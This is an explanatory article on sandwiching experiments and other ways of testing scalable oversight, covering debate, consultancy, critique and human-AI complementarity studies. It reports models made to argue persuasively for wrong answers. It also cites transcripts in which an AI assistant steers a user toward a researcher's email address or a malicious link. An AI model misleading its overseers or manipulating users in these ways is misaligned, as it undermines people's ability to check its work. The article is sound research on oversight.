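# Sandwiching and other ways to test scalable oversight

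## The basic design: non-experts, a model and experts

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more, or can do more, than its supervisors. Sandwiching is a kind of experiment for testing proposed solutions while experts can still check the outcome. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed it in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*.

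Cotra's leading example was health advice. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its language model at the time, on an enormous amount of text about symptoms and remedies, perhaps enough for it to advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. But the training taught GPT-3 to continue text the way internet text usually continues, so someone who simply asked it for advice was liable to get an imitation of one of those strangers. The problem was how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell when they had it.

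In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) later tested the health case by giving 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asking them which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do. Some could consult a chatbot, while a control group used a search engine or whatever else they would normally use at home. The models, all from 2024, named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the whole scenario directly. People consulting the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group. This was partly because some users left out symptoms. But the chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, and many users then failed to include it in their answer. Users hardly filtered the chatbots' suggestions, as 34.0% of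 the suggested conditions were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions users finally listed.

### Why oversight is hard to test

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted. As *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts, Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of making good use of the limited time people have to oversee training. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) moved the emphasis from time to ability, writing of systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Later work mostly follows them. *Confirmation bias* (2025), for instance, describes the field as the design of protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

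Raters' ability matters because developers train models partly on human ratings. If raters cannot see a flaw in an answer, training rewards the flaw along with the rest of the answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation pressure will concentrate the remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

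Scalable oversight methods are hard to test. People have little need for one on a task they can check themselves, and it may only get in their way. But if nobody can check the task, testers can't tell a method that works from one that produces convincing errors. There is also little practical experience to draw on, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production.

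### Cotra's proposal

Cotra's solution was to use two groups of people. A model can be "narrowly superhuman", meaning better at some task than a sizeable group of people, without being better than everyone. The researcher therefore places the model between a less capable group and a more capable one, then looks for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the other group's judgements. *Confirmation bias* traces an earlier form of the idea to Irving and Askell in 2019.

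In each of the proposal's three examples, experts first train a model with their own demonstrations and feedback, and that model's performance becomes the target.

- **Coding.** Software engineers train a model to write short functions that solve simple puzzles. People who cannot code, or could not solve the puzzles, then try to train one that does as well.
- **A specialist subject.** Economists or physicists train a model to answer long-form questions in their field, and people who know very little of the field try to match the result.
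- **Translation.** People fluent in both English and French train a translator. The other group is fluent in one of the languages and has at best a dictionary for the other.

Cotra wanted tasks like these because they are "fuzzy", meaning that nobody can write down a simple formula for a good answer. Go is a bad test case because its rules determine who won, and that signal was enough to train DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero to play better than any human. The nearest existing work was a 2020 project in which OpenAI researchers trained a model on human ratings to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries beat the ones the posts' own writers had supplied. But the raters could tell a good summary from a bad one, and sandwiching is meant to use raters who can't.

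Cotra left open how the weaker group should manage this, but guessed that it would take some mixture of using models to explain technical terms or fetch and summarise papers, dividing a problem among many people, getting models to give their reasons in simpler terms, and training the human workers better. Making the model larger did not count, even though it might well improve the answers, because the aim was to draw out ability the model already had. Not everyone thought the plan addressed the hard part of the problem. One commenter objected that people may not understand what they want well enough even to ask the right questions.

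### From proposal to procedure

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, turned the proposal into an experimental procedure with three roles. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it properly, but lack some skill or knowledge they need to do it reliably or to supervise a model that does. The model has most or all of the skill and knowledge the task requires, but nobody can count on it to use them. The experts can judge the work and honestly try to do so, and their judgement represents the best supervision anyone could give.

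The non-experts may not get any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. In the health case, people without clinical training would have to get sound advice from the model without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature. They might ask each question in many different ways and accept only answers that stay the same and come with reasonable-sounding evidence. Bowman and colleagues suggest this as something to try first, without promising that it works. The ban on expert help is there because people overseeing a system that has surpassed all human knowledge of a subject will have no textbooks to consult. It is artificial in the health case, where textbooks exist and anyone with a real illness should use them.

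The work then runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts repeatedly try to get the model to do the task well, stopping when they are convinced that it performs satisfactorily. The experts take part only after that, when they examine the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model trained under their careful supervision. This completes one round of the outer loop, and the researchers can then revise the oversight method and send non-experts through the inner loop again. At the end of the outer loop, the researchers judge whether any version of this type of method is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do.

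Bowman and colleagues ultimately want to do without the outer loop. They want methods that let people carry out the inner loop correctly "on the first attempt", across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. While experts can still check the answers, a failed method leads to another round of research. Once a system outdoes every expert, no one can tell the non-experts that they stopped too early, and the error shows up when the system is used. The experiment therefore also tests whether the non-experts' confidence is justified. Confidence in wrong answers is the most serious failure, but reaching the right answers without being able to tell that they are right is only a partial success.

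### Capable and aligned

The design depends on separating what a model can do from what it does when asked. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if it performs well after a small or moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning (further training on a modest amount of good data) or a prompt containing a few worked examples. If so little is enough, the model must already have had most of the skill. They call a model misaligned on the task if it is capable in this sense but still does badly when just asked the question, without examples.

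This is a thin notion of misalignment. It involves no hidden goals, and a model that misreads what kind of answer the user wants would qualify. GPT-3 playing a random internet user fits it well. The definition separates misalignment from a lack of knowledge. If the model lacks the medical knowledge, supervision can't produce it, and the experiment doesn't test oversight. In practice the two failures are hard to distinguish, and Bowman and colleagues concede that their own prompting tests were weak evidence of misalignment. They relied on the fact that people in conversation with their model got better answers than the model gave alone.

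### Methods to put in the middle

A sandwiching experiment can test any method by which people use or train a model more capable than themselves. The simplest method is free conversation with the model. A more structured method is called an oversight protocol, a fixed procedure by which an overseer questions or checks the stronger model. The overseer is the person or weaker model that has to decide whether the answer is right. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the overseer picks one. In consultancy, which mostly serves as a comparison for debate, a single model argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters, who usually assign the wrong one half the time. In critique, a model points out flaws in a proposed answer and the overseer decides whether they are real.

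Debate suits sandwiching, whether or not it works as an oversight method, because one debater has to make the best case it can for a wrong answer. Even a model that normally tries to help will then produce skilled, misleading argument, so the overseers face something closer to an untrustworthy system than a well-behaved chatbot would be. Consultancy can also require a model to argue for a wrong answer, which some researchers consider a defect in a baseline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer, because forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look worse than it is.

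### Two shortcuts and what they cost

The full procedure is expensive, and Bowman and colleagues did not carry it out themselves. They introduced two relaxations, which many later studies share.

One version of the design leaves the model fixed. Participants can talk to it but cannot retrain it or look inside it. The goal is good answers from the person and the model together, whereas Cotra wanted a model that performs well on its own. Bowman and colleagues argue that success here is nearly as good as success in the full design, because a team that can reliably draw out the right answers could later use them as training data. Failure is harder to interpret, because many possible methods need retraining or inspection of the model, and a study that rules these out cannot show that they would have failed too.

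The other relaxation drops the live experts and scores the answers against an existing answer key, the ground truth. This requires a task with definite answers, such as multiple-choice questions, which moves the experiment away from the fuzzy tasks that motivated it. It also removes the upper comparison, which is how well the same model would have done under expert supervision. Without that comparison, if participants get three quarters of the questions right, researchers can't tell how much of the shortfall better oversight could have recovered.

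Bowman and colleagues made a further compromise in their own trial, in which people using a chatbot outscored both the chatbot alone and people without it. They showed participants the correct answer after each question. This encouraged participants to try different ways of questioning the model, and the researchers doubted that it taught them anything about the subject that they could reuse. But it also meant that participants didn't have to work out whether their approach was reliable, which is much of the difficulty the design is meant to reproduce.

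In some recent studies, language models take over human roles. Elasky and colleagues replace the non-expert with a weaker model, which is called artificial sandwiching. They use fixed models, programming problems that come with test cases, and logic puzzles with known solutions. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, defined the three roles much as Bowman and colleagues had and applied them to people who want a website built but cannot specify it as a professional would. In their main test, however, one language model played the non-expert user and another stood in for the expert, counting how many of the user's intended requirements appeared in the final document. They also checked the simulated user against real users and had people score some of the finished websites.

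### Choosing a task

A sandwiching project is worth running only if its task meets four conditions. There must be an aligned metric, which is a trustworthy way to tell whether the model's work has really improved. The model must be narrowly superhuman, able to do better at the task than the people who will supervise it. There must be headroom, so that ordinary methods fall well short of what the model could achieve, mainly because of poor supervision rather than lack of ability. And the researchers need a natural approach, preferably a simple one, that they expect to beat those methods.

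One early plan shows how meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. A model answers questions that require combining information from several parts of a document. The document nearly fills the model's context (the amount of text it can take in at once), but each person who gives the model training feedback sees only short snippets of perhaps 200 tokens (about 150 words).

The plan's author gave the task five out of five for its metric, because people who read the whole document can say whether an answer is right. The model's superiority scored three. The model is superior only because the experimenters have restricted what the labellers may read, and it is hard to find questions that a model can answer but that require more than finding a single passage. Headroom scored two. A model that had learned to answer questions about short documents might do nearly as well on long ones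 without clever supervision, and a bigger model would probably do better still. This counts against the task because, in an ideal one, a bigger model would do no better and the fault would therefore lie in the supervision.

The plan of attack calls for one model that judges whether a snippet supports an answer, another that searches the document for the most convincing snippet, and a third that picks the answer with the best support. Labellers only need to see the snippet they are judging. But the search may fail on questions that take several steps, because a passage can look irrelevant until the reader has found another one. A quotation can also mislead when taken out of context, and a labeller who sees only the quotation can't tell when this has happened.

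## What experiments with non-experts have found

Bowman and colleagues ran the first trial of sandwiching in 2022, and people working with the model did better than either alone. Later experiments used stronger models and often questions that participants knew less about. In most of these experiments, people added little to the model's accuracy or lowered it.

### The 2022 trial

The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), which Anthropic had trained on human ratings to be helpful. Participants used it to answer four-option multiple-choice questions from two tests, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU draws largely on practice exams for school pupils, undergraduates and professionals, so the model could supply specialist knowledge that most people lack. QuALITY tests comprehension of short stories about 5,000 words long. An educated adult can answer its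 questions after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five. The model had the whole story in its conversation.

For each task, five people hired through the data-labelling company Surge AI answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. Working alone, one person in each group scored well above the model's best result, with 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues excluded both, since someone who outperforms the model can't represent a non-expert. They could not fully rule out cheating, but thought that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. The exclusions follow from the design, but they removed the two of the ten participants whom the model was least likely to help.

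The others' accuracy, in percent, compares with the model's as follows.

| | MMLU (exam questions) | QuALITY (stories, five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, with the best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published estimates for experts (MMLU) or readers without a time limit (QuALITY) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

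In the best prompting method, the researchers had the model reason step by step 20 times and kept the reasoning that a model of human preferences scored highest. On MMLU they also gave it five solved examples. A single person talking to the model still beat this method by about ten points on both tasks. On MMLU, though, the model was hardly more capable than the people overseeing it. Asked directly, it got the same score as they did alone, and a weighted vote among the four unaided participants matched its best result.

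Participants also rated their confidence on each question, and Bowman and colleagues computed the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. With the model's help, this error fell from 17 to 7 points on QuALITY, where people working alone had been underconfident. On MMLU it doubled from 6 to 12 points, because average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while accuracy reached only 75.4%. Voting made the overconfidence worse. The four MMLU participants reached the maximum joint confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 questions, and about 16 of those answers (19%) were wrong. They made these mistakes even though they were making a serious effort and the model had been trained only to be helpful.

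In their notes, participants reported that on MMLU they came to trust the model on single facts but to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions and background before asking for an answer, so that a wrong suggestion would not influence their thinking. They also asked the model about each option in a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between, and took inconsistent replies as a sign of uncertainty. One participant found that using several approaches on each question gave them "a natural way to cross-examine the assistant's answers". Correcting the model's mistakes worked well, but the model also accepted mistaken corrections. On QuALITY, where the time limit left little room for cross-examination, participants asked for a quotation from the story and then looked it up.

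### Knowing or deferring

It is unclear how much of the gain came from these tactics. *Confirmation bias* reports a reanalysis of the conversation logs, in which participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in MMLU conversations that led to a correct answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants were also less likely to be right when they sent more than one message or reset the conversation. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference.

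People presumably talked longest about the questions they found hardest, so the long conversations did not necessarily hurt their accuracy and may have helped. But the pattern fits a simple strategy, in which people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

A rough calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows that this strategy could produce the MMLU result by itself. Suppose that people know the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guess blindly among the four options on the rest. Their accuracy alone is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and setting this equal to the observed 57.2% gives a *k* of about 0.43. Now let them answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the others. If the model is right 57.2% of the time on those too, their accuracy becomes

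0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756.

This is almost exactly the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues observed, and nobody has to catch the model in a mistake to achieve it.

The calculation assumes that people can tell which questions they can answer, which is plausible for MMLU, where unaided participants' confidence matched their accuracy fairly well. It also assumes that the model is equally accurate on the questions people can't answer, which is probably generous, since those questions are likely to be harder for the model too. If the model were right on only 50% of them, the strategy would yield 71.5%, and cross-examination would have to account for the other four points or so. But participants often asked the model to reason aloud, which makes it more accurate. At the 65.6% accuracy the model reached with its best prompting, deferring to it would have yielded 80%, more than participants achieved.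 The near-perfect match between the calculation and participants' actual accuracy is therefore partly luck.

For QuALITY, the same steps give a *k* of about 0.31. Participants who deferred to the model's direct answers, 59.2% of which were correct, would then score 72.0%, almost five points below the observed 76.8%. If they deferred to its best-prompted answers, they would score 77.3%. With only 100 questions, the five-point gap could be due to chance, or participants may have prompted the model well. The gap could also reflect real oversight, because a reader can check a quotation against the story, whereas the MMLU participants had nothing to check the model's facts against.

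If a model answers a share *m* of the questions correctly, a person using this strategy raises its accuracy by *k*(1 − *m*), the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. Someone who knows none of the answers therefore adds nothing. With *k* at 0.43, a person adds 18 points to a model that is right 57.2% of the time, but only about four points to one that is right 90% of the time.

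### Questions outside people's knowledge

*Confirmation bias* also reports two new experiments, designed so that participants would know little about the subjects. The two-option questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The models' answers were right 75% of the time, and the researchers told participants that the AI was usually but not always correct.

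In one experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, first alone and then after a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The instructions included the tactics that had seemed to work in 2022, and people typically spent about seven minutes on a question. Alone they got 55% right, barely better than chance. The conversation raised this to 71%, still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer.

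The model had been wrong on exactly one of each participant's four questions, so we can work out what people's scepticism achieved. They reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, but their overall score of 71% implies that they missed roughly 100 of the 576 it had got right. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation after all, and another 12 came from slips, lucky guesses and the like. In the remaining 40, people did what an overseer should do, catching the model in contradictions or working out the answer from its replies to several different questions.

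Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better than the others', but in an exploratory analysis they did better on questions where the model's original answer was wrong.

The other experiment gave people much more time and a way to check the facts. The researchers paid 106 freelancers in Britain $17.50 a question to work through 48 questions over several weeks. Participants read an answer and supporting argument from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using other AI systems. Half also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Participants with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without it. The quality of the lists may partly explain why they didn't help, since experts judged only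 about 40% of the suggested questions likely to guide a non-expert productively.

Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also got 73% right. Web research and GPT-4 were thus about equally reliable. Participants who had both did no better, although combining two such sources should improve accuracy if their mistakes differ. After their research, these participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller in those cases. This happened even among later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The researchers' explanation is confirmation bias. People may have become surer of GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

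Individual scores fit this explanation. Scores clustered around 74% among people who had seen GPT-4's answer, but ranged from 50% to 90% in the unaided group of ten, two of whom beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. But the researchers recruited the unaided group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, and ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer did harm.

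The researchers also tried to get a model to copy good human oversight. They gave GPT-3.5 conversations that participants had in the first experiment and told it to imitate their strategy on 72 similar questions, of which it normally got 75% right. The researchers aimed for a gain of ten percentage points, but no participant's conversations produced one. The best result, 84.9%, came from the conversations of a participant who used long exchanges mainly to get the model to reconsider its first answer. Training a later model, GPT-4o, on the research records of the second experiment's two top scorers did not improve its answers.

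### Dividing the questions between people and models

People who are less accurate than a model overall can still be useful if someone can work out which questions to give them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found this in fact-checking. Complementarity means that a person and a model together do better than either alone. The paper's AI system searched the web to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, and gave each sentence a verdict and a confidence level. It was right on 87.7% of them, while the majority verdict of several human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the system reported the least confidence, it was right only 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

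Jain's team then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the system's output on low-confidence sentences. Seeing search results and selected quotations without a verdict raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the system's reasoning and verdict did better when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong, with no significant gain overall.

The combined accuracy reached 91.3% when raters who had seen only the evidence handled the low-confidence sentences. Practice may explain some of that last improvement, because these raters came from a pool that had already worked on the task. In a later round, individual raters scored 82.7% on the full set without help, up from 75.1% at the start. Jain and colleagues report that showing these practised raters the evidence no longer made a difference, and that showing them the full output with its verdict and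 confidence made them less accurate.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the approach in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, factual searches, puzzles, the QuALITY stories, and transcripts that people had to check for suspicious behavior by an AI assistant. GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, answered each question 20 times. The researchers also recruited 420 people online and collected at least three human answers to each question.

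The researchers set aside one source on which the model was almost perfect, used 40% of the other questions to tune their method, and tested it on the remaining 952. The model alone got 68.9% right, and the human majority got 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between the two answers, based on how confident the model and the people were, got 69.3%, or about four more questions than the model alone.

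People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even always choosing correctly between their answers would have raised accuracy to no more than about 78%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, that 8.9% would have been between 15% and 16%. People and the model therefore tended to fail on the same questions, which is a reason to doubt the know-or-defer calculation's assumption that the model does equally well on the questions people can't answer.

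The rule captured very little even of the 8.9%, because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the deception transcripts, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right judgements from wrong ones. Yet in one set of these transcripts, people noticed social manipulation that the model missed, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model was better at spotting technical threats such as suspicious links.

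Xu and colleagues also tested two forms of help on 122 questions where the model's confidence was low. In top-2 assistance, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. But most of the benefit came on questions where the model's answer was right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. When the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and people still adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time.

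In subtask delegation, the model split each question into parts, about nine on average, and passed the parts on which its confidence was low to people. It then assembled the final answer. The numbers for each source are tiny, but they differ a great deal:

- **Factual searches.** The majority answer was right on 11 of 20 questions, compared with 9 for people without help. Many of these questions require several separate look-ups, which people can do one at a time.
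- **Stories.** The score rose from 6 to 10 out of 16. People can take little credit for this, since the model passed them almost none of the parts and got 10 right on its own anyway.
- **Graduate-level science.** The score fell from 6 to 1 out of 12. Most of these questions required people to weigh several technical constraints together, and on some of them the model was confident about every part and still wrong.
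- **Deception transcripts.** All 17 judgements were wrong, although people without help had got 9 right. The model had split up the topic of the conversation and left out the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link, and the model turned this into ten subtasks about gardening.

The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.4 points, so it cannot show whether combining the answers helped at all. The participants, who were not experts, could use the internet and other AI tools even in the "unassisted" condition, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. If many used AI, some of the human answers were partly AI answers, and human and AI mistakes would look more alike than they really are.

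### Why people add less than in 2022

The best-supported explanation is that the models have become better at the tasks than the people supervising them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations. Combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

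The average result was already negative in experiments from around the time of the first sandwiching trial, so results did not simply turn from good to bad after 2022. The sandwiching trial succeeded with a model that, when asked directly, was no more accurate than the participants on exam questions. The model was 20 points more accurate than the participants in the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, and 19 points more accurate in the one by Xu and colleagues.

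A lead like this matters because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues examined, and they suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. One study in their collection used the same procedure for different tasks, each with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People sorting pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%.

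The type of task may also make the results look worse than they are. The losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27), and most of the experiments with non-experts described here used questions of that kind. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (*g* = 0.19), though not distinguishable from zero.

Participants in the 2022 trial also had an easier job in one respect, because each question included all the information the model needed. In the health study by Bean and colleagues, the researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the user's first message left out information the model needed in 16 of them. The chatbot could also give inconsistent advice. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down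 in a dark room. A user without medical training would have had little chance of telling from the reply that the second piece of advice was dangerous.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful explanation, that most experiments give people no chance to learn when the AI is reliable. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the human–AI team tended to do better than either one alone (*g* = 0.30, with an interval that included zero). When they received explanations but no feedback, the team did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31).

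Bowman and colleagues did reveal the answers, which might have contributed to their result. But their participants' accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so either they learned very quickly or the feedback had little effect. None of the studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed varied only the feedback, so the difference they found may have some other cause.

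## Ways to create a capability gap

The gap between overseer and model can be in knowledge, information, time, tools or skill. Researchers can recruit people who already know less than the model, or they can create a gap by withholding something from the overseer or giving the model something extra. Each kind of gap imitates a different difficulty that people may have with future systems, so an oversight method that works for one may fail for another.

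### Recruiting people who know less

The simplest approach is to choose overseers who don't know the subject and change nothing else, as in Cotra's examples. This imitates a future in which models have knowledge that no human has.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten scientific and technological topics that the public rarely hears about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules). Across five conditions, 507 people recruited online chose between a true and a false statement, then chose again after getting some form of help. In the main debate condition, they read arguments by two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

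The debate group ended only modestly above the 50% that guessing would give. It also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The groups started low partly because the researchers balanced each one so that about half its members began with a false general belief about the topic.

Participants' expertise is hard to control, as the two people excluded from the 2022 trial showed, and people working online can look things up. Experiments with laypeople may also understate what expert overseers could do. A biologist overseeing a system that knows more biology would still know how biologists test a claim and which sources they trust, which a layperson doesn't.

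### Allowing less time or less text

Under a time limit, the overseer has the same material as the model but too little time to use it. This imitates a world in which AI systems produce more work than anyone can review carefully.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tried this with the QuALITY stories. They hired writers to read each story in full and argue for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, with one to three supporting quotations. Then 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds to choose an answer. They had the story open and could click on a quotation to go to its place in the text.

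On about half the questions, the wrong answer met both of the researchers' criteria for a tempting alternative. On these, workers scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% when they also had the quotations, and 71.7% when they had the arguments as well.

One possible reason was that the arguments included no rebuttals. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments, raised the time limit to five minutes and kept only the better half of the judges from a pilot. Judges who saw only quotations got 74.8% right, while those who also saw the arguments and counter-arguments got 72.2%, and the difference was not significant.

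The time limit may not have been what held workers back in the first of these experiments. The median worker finished in about a minute, and pilot tests showed virtually no difference between limits of 60 and 120 seconds. Workers could also search the story, and they got about two thirds of the questions right without help, so the gap was never very wide. A time limit also means that overseers who read the arguments meant to help them have less time to read the story.

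When context is limited, the overseer has plenty of time but only part of the material, like the labellers who see only snippets in the early plan. This imitates work too large for one person to read, but it fails when the missing part would change the meaning of the rest.

### Hiding the story

The strictest version shows the judge only the passages that the debaters quote. This kind of gap, called an information asymmetry, imitates a case where an AI system has seen evidence its overseers have not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) both use science fiction stories from QuALITY to create this gap. Fiction is useful here because a judge can't work out what happens in a story from general knowledge.

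The debaters see the question, two possible answers and the whole story. The judge sees the question, the answers and the debaters' arguments, but not the story. In the version by Khan and colleagues, two copies of a language model each defend one answer for three rounds. They write simultaneously in each round, seeing only the earlier rounds, and can first reason in a private scratchpad. Each argument can be up to 150 words long. A consultant, who has no opponent, gets 300 words so that the judge reads about the same amount in both conditions.

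A debater puts special marks around any words it presents as a quotation. A program then checks whether those words appear exactly in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels the quotation as verified or unverified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. The check can show that the words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater says they mean or that the next sentence doesn't contradict them.

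Michael and colleagues used people as debaters, most of them from New York University's debating team. Each turn allowed 750 characters, of which 250 could be certified quotations. Judges could ask for as many rounds as they liked, but enough rounds would reveal the whole story and close the gap, so the researchers deducted a little from the judge's score for every extra round. The average debate revealed 3.5% of the story.

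The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent.

| | Judge's access to the story | Without arguments | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds, plus quotations | 73.3 | – | 71.7 | – |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Five minutes, plus quotations | 74.8 | – | 72.2 | – |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | about 50 | 74 | 84 | 92.5 (estimate) |
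| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Quotations only | about 50 | 80 | 78 | 92.5 (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations only | 60 | 78 | 88 | at least 89 (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, model as judge | Quotations only | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |

Debate beat consultancy when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. GPT-4 used far fewer quotations, often repeated them, and was bad at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues got better debates from a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, partly by having it write 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive.

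Hiding the story may not be the only reason the later experiments succeeded where Parrish and colleagues failed. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to quotations, while the later experiments compared debate with consultancy, which is an easier test to pass. The later experiments also used more rounds.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of the hidden text. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater both on tasks where an article was hidden from the judge and on tasks where nothing was hidden. When an article was hidden, every judge model except the weakest did better with debate than alone. On text-only tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. On those same tasks, the weakest judge did better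 alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. The two sets of tasks also differed in subject and difficulty, so the comparison was still not controlled.

### What the quotations contribute

When the story is hidden from the judge, a quotation can supply the missing fact, and the judge can usually understand it at once. Khan and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the debates. A model judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate when it saw quotations and arguments, and least accurate when it saw only arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations reduced accuracy because it gave the debater defending the wrong answer more room to mislead. In a survey of the human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. The most common reason these judges got a debate wrong, present in 67% of cases, was that the debater with the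 right answer had chosen poor evidence.

The amount of quoted text does not fully explain how well judges do. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did, 5.8% on average, but their judges still did worse. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant was defending the wrong answer and the judge failed to get the key evidence out of them. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can supply the passage the other side left out.

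These experiments therefore support the narrow conclusion that debate can bring out concealed facts for a judge who would know how to use them. A superhuman reasoner's arguments may pose a different problem. A judge might see every line of a proof but be unable to tell whether line 40 follows from line 39. Quotations won't help, because the judge already has the whole proof. Khan and colleagues list as a limitation that their debaters and judges differed only in access to information. Michael and colleagues add that on some questions both debaters' best arguments may be too complex for the judge to understand, leaving the debate in a stalemate.

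One way to tell an information gap from a reasoning gap is to give the overseer the missing information. On QuALITY, the model judge's accuracy rose from 48% to 92.5% when it could read the story, so nearly all of its disadvantage was a lack of information. If an overseer has every relevant fact and still can't answer, the gap is in reasoning. Gaps in expertise usually involve both. A layperson judging a medical diagnosis may lack a fact that one sentence could supply, or the years of training needed to weigh that fact against others.

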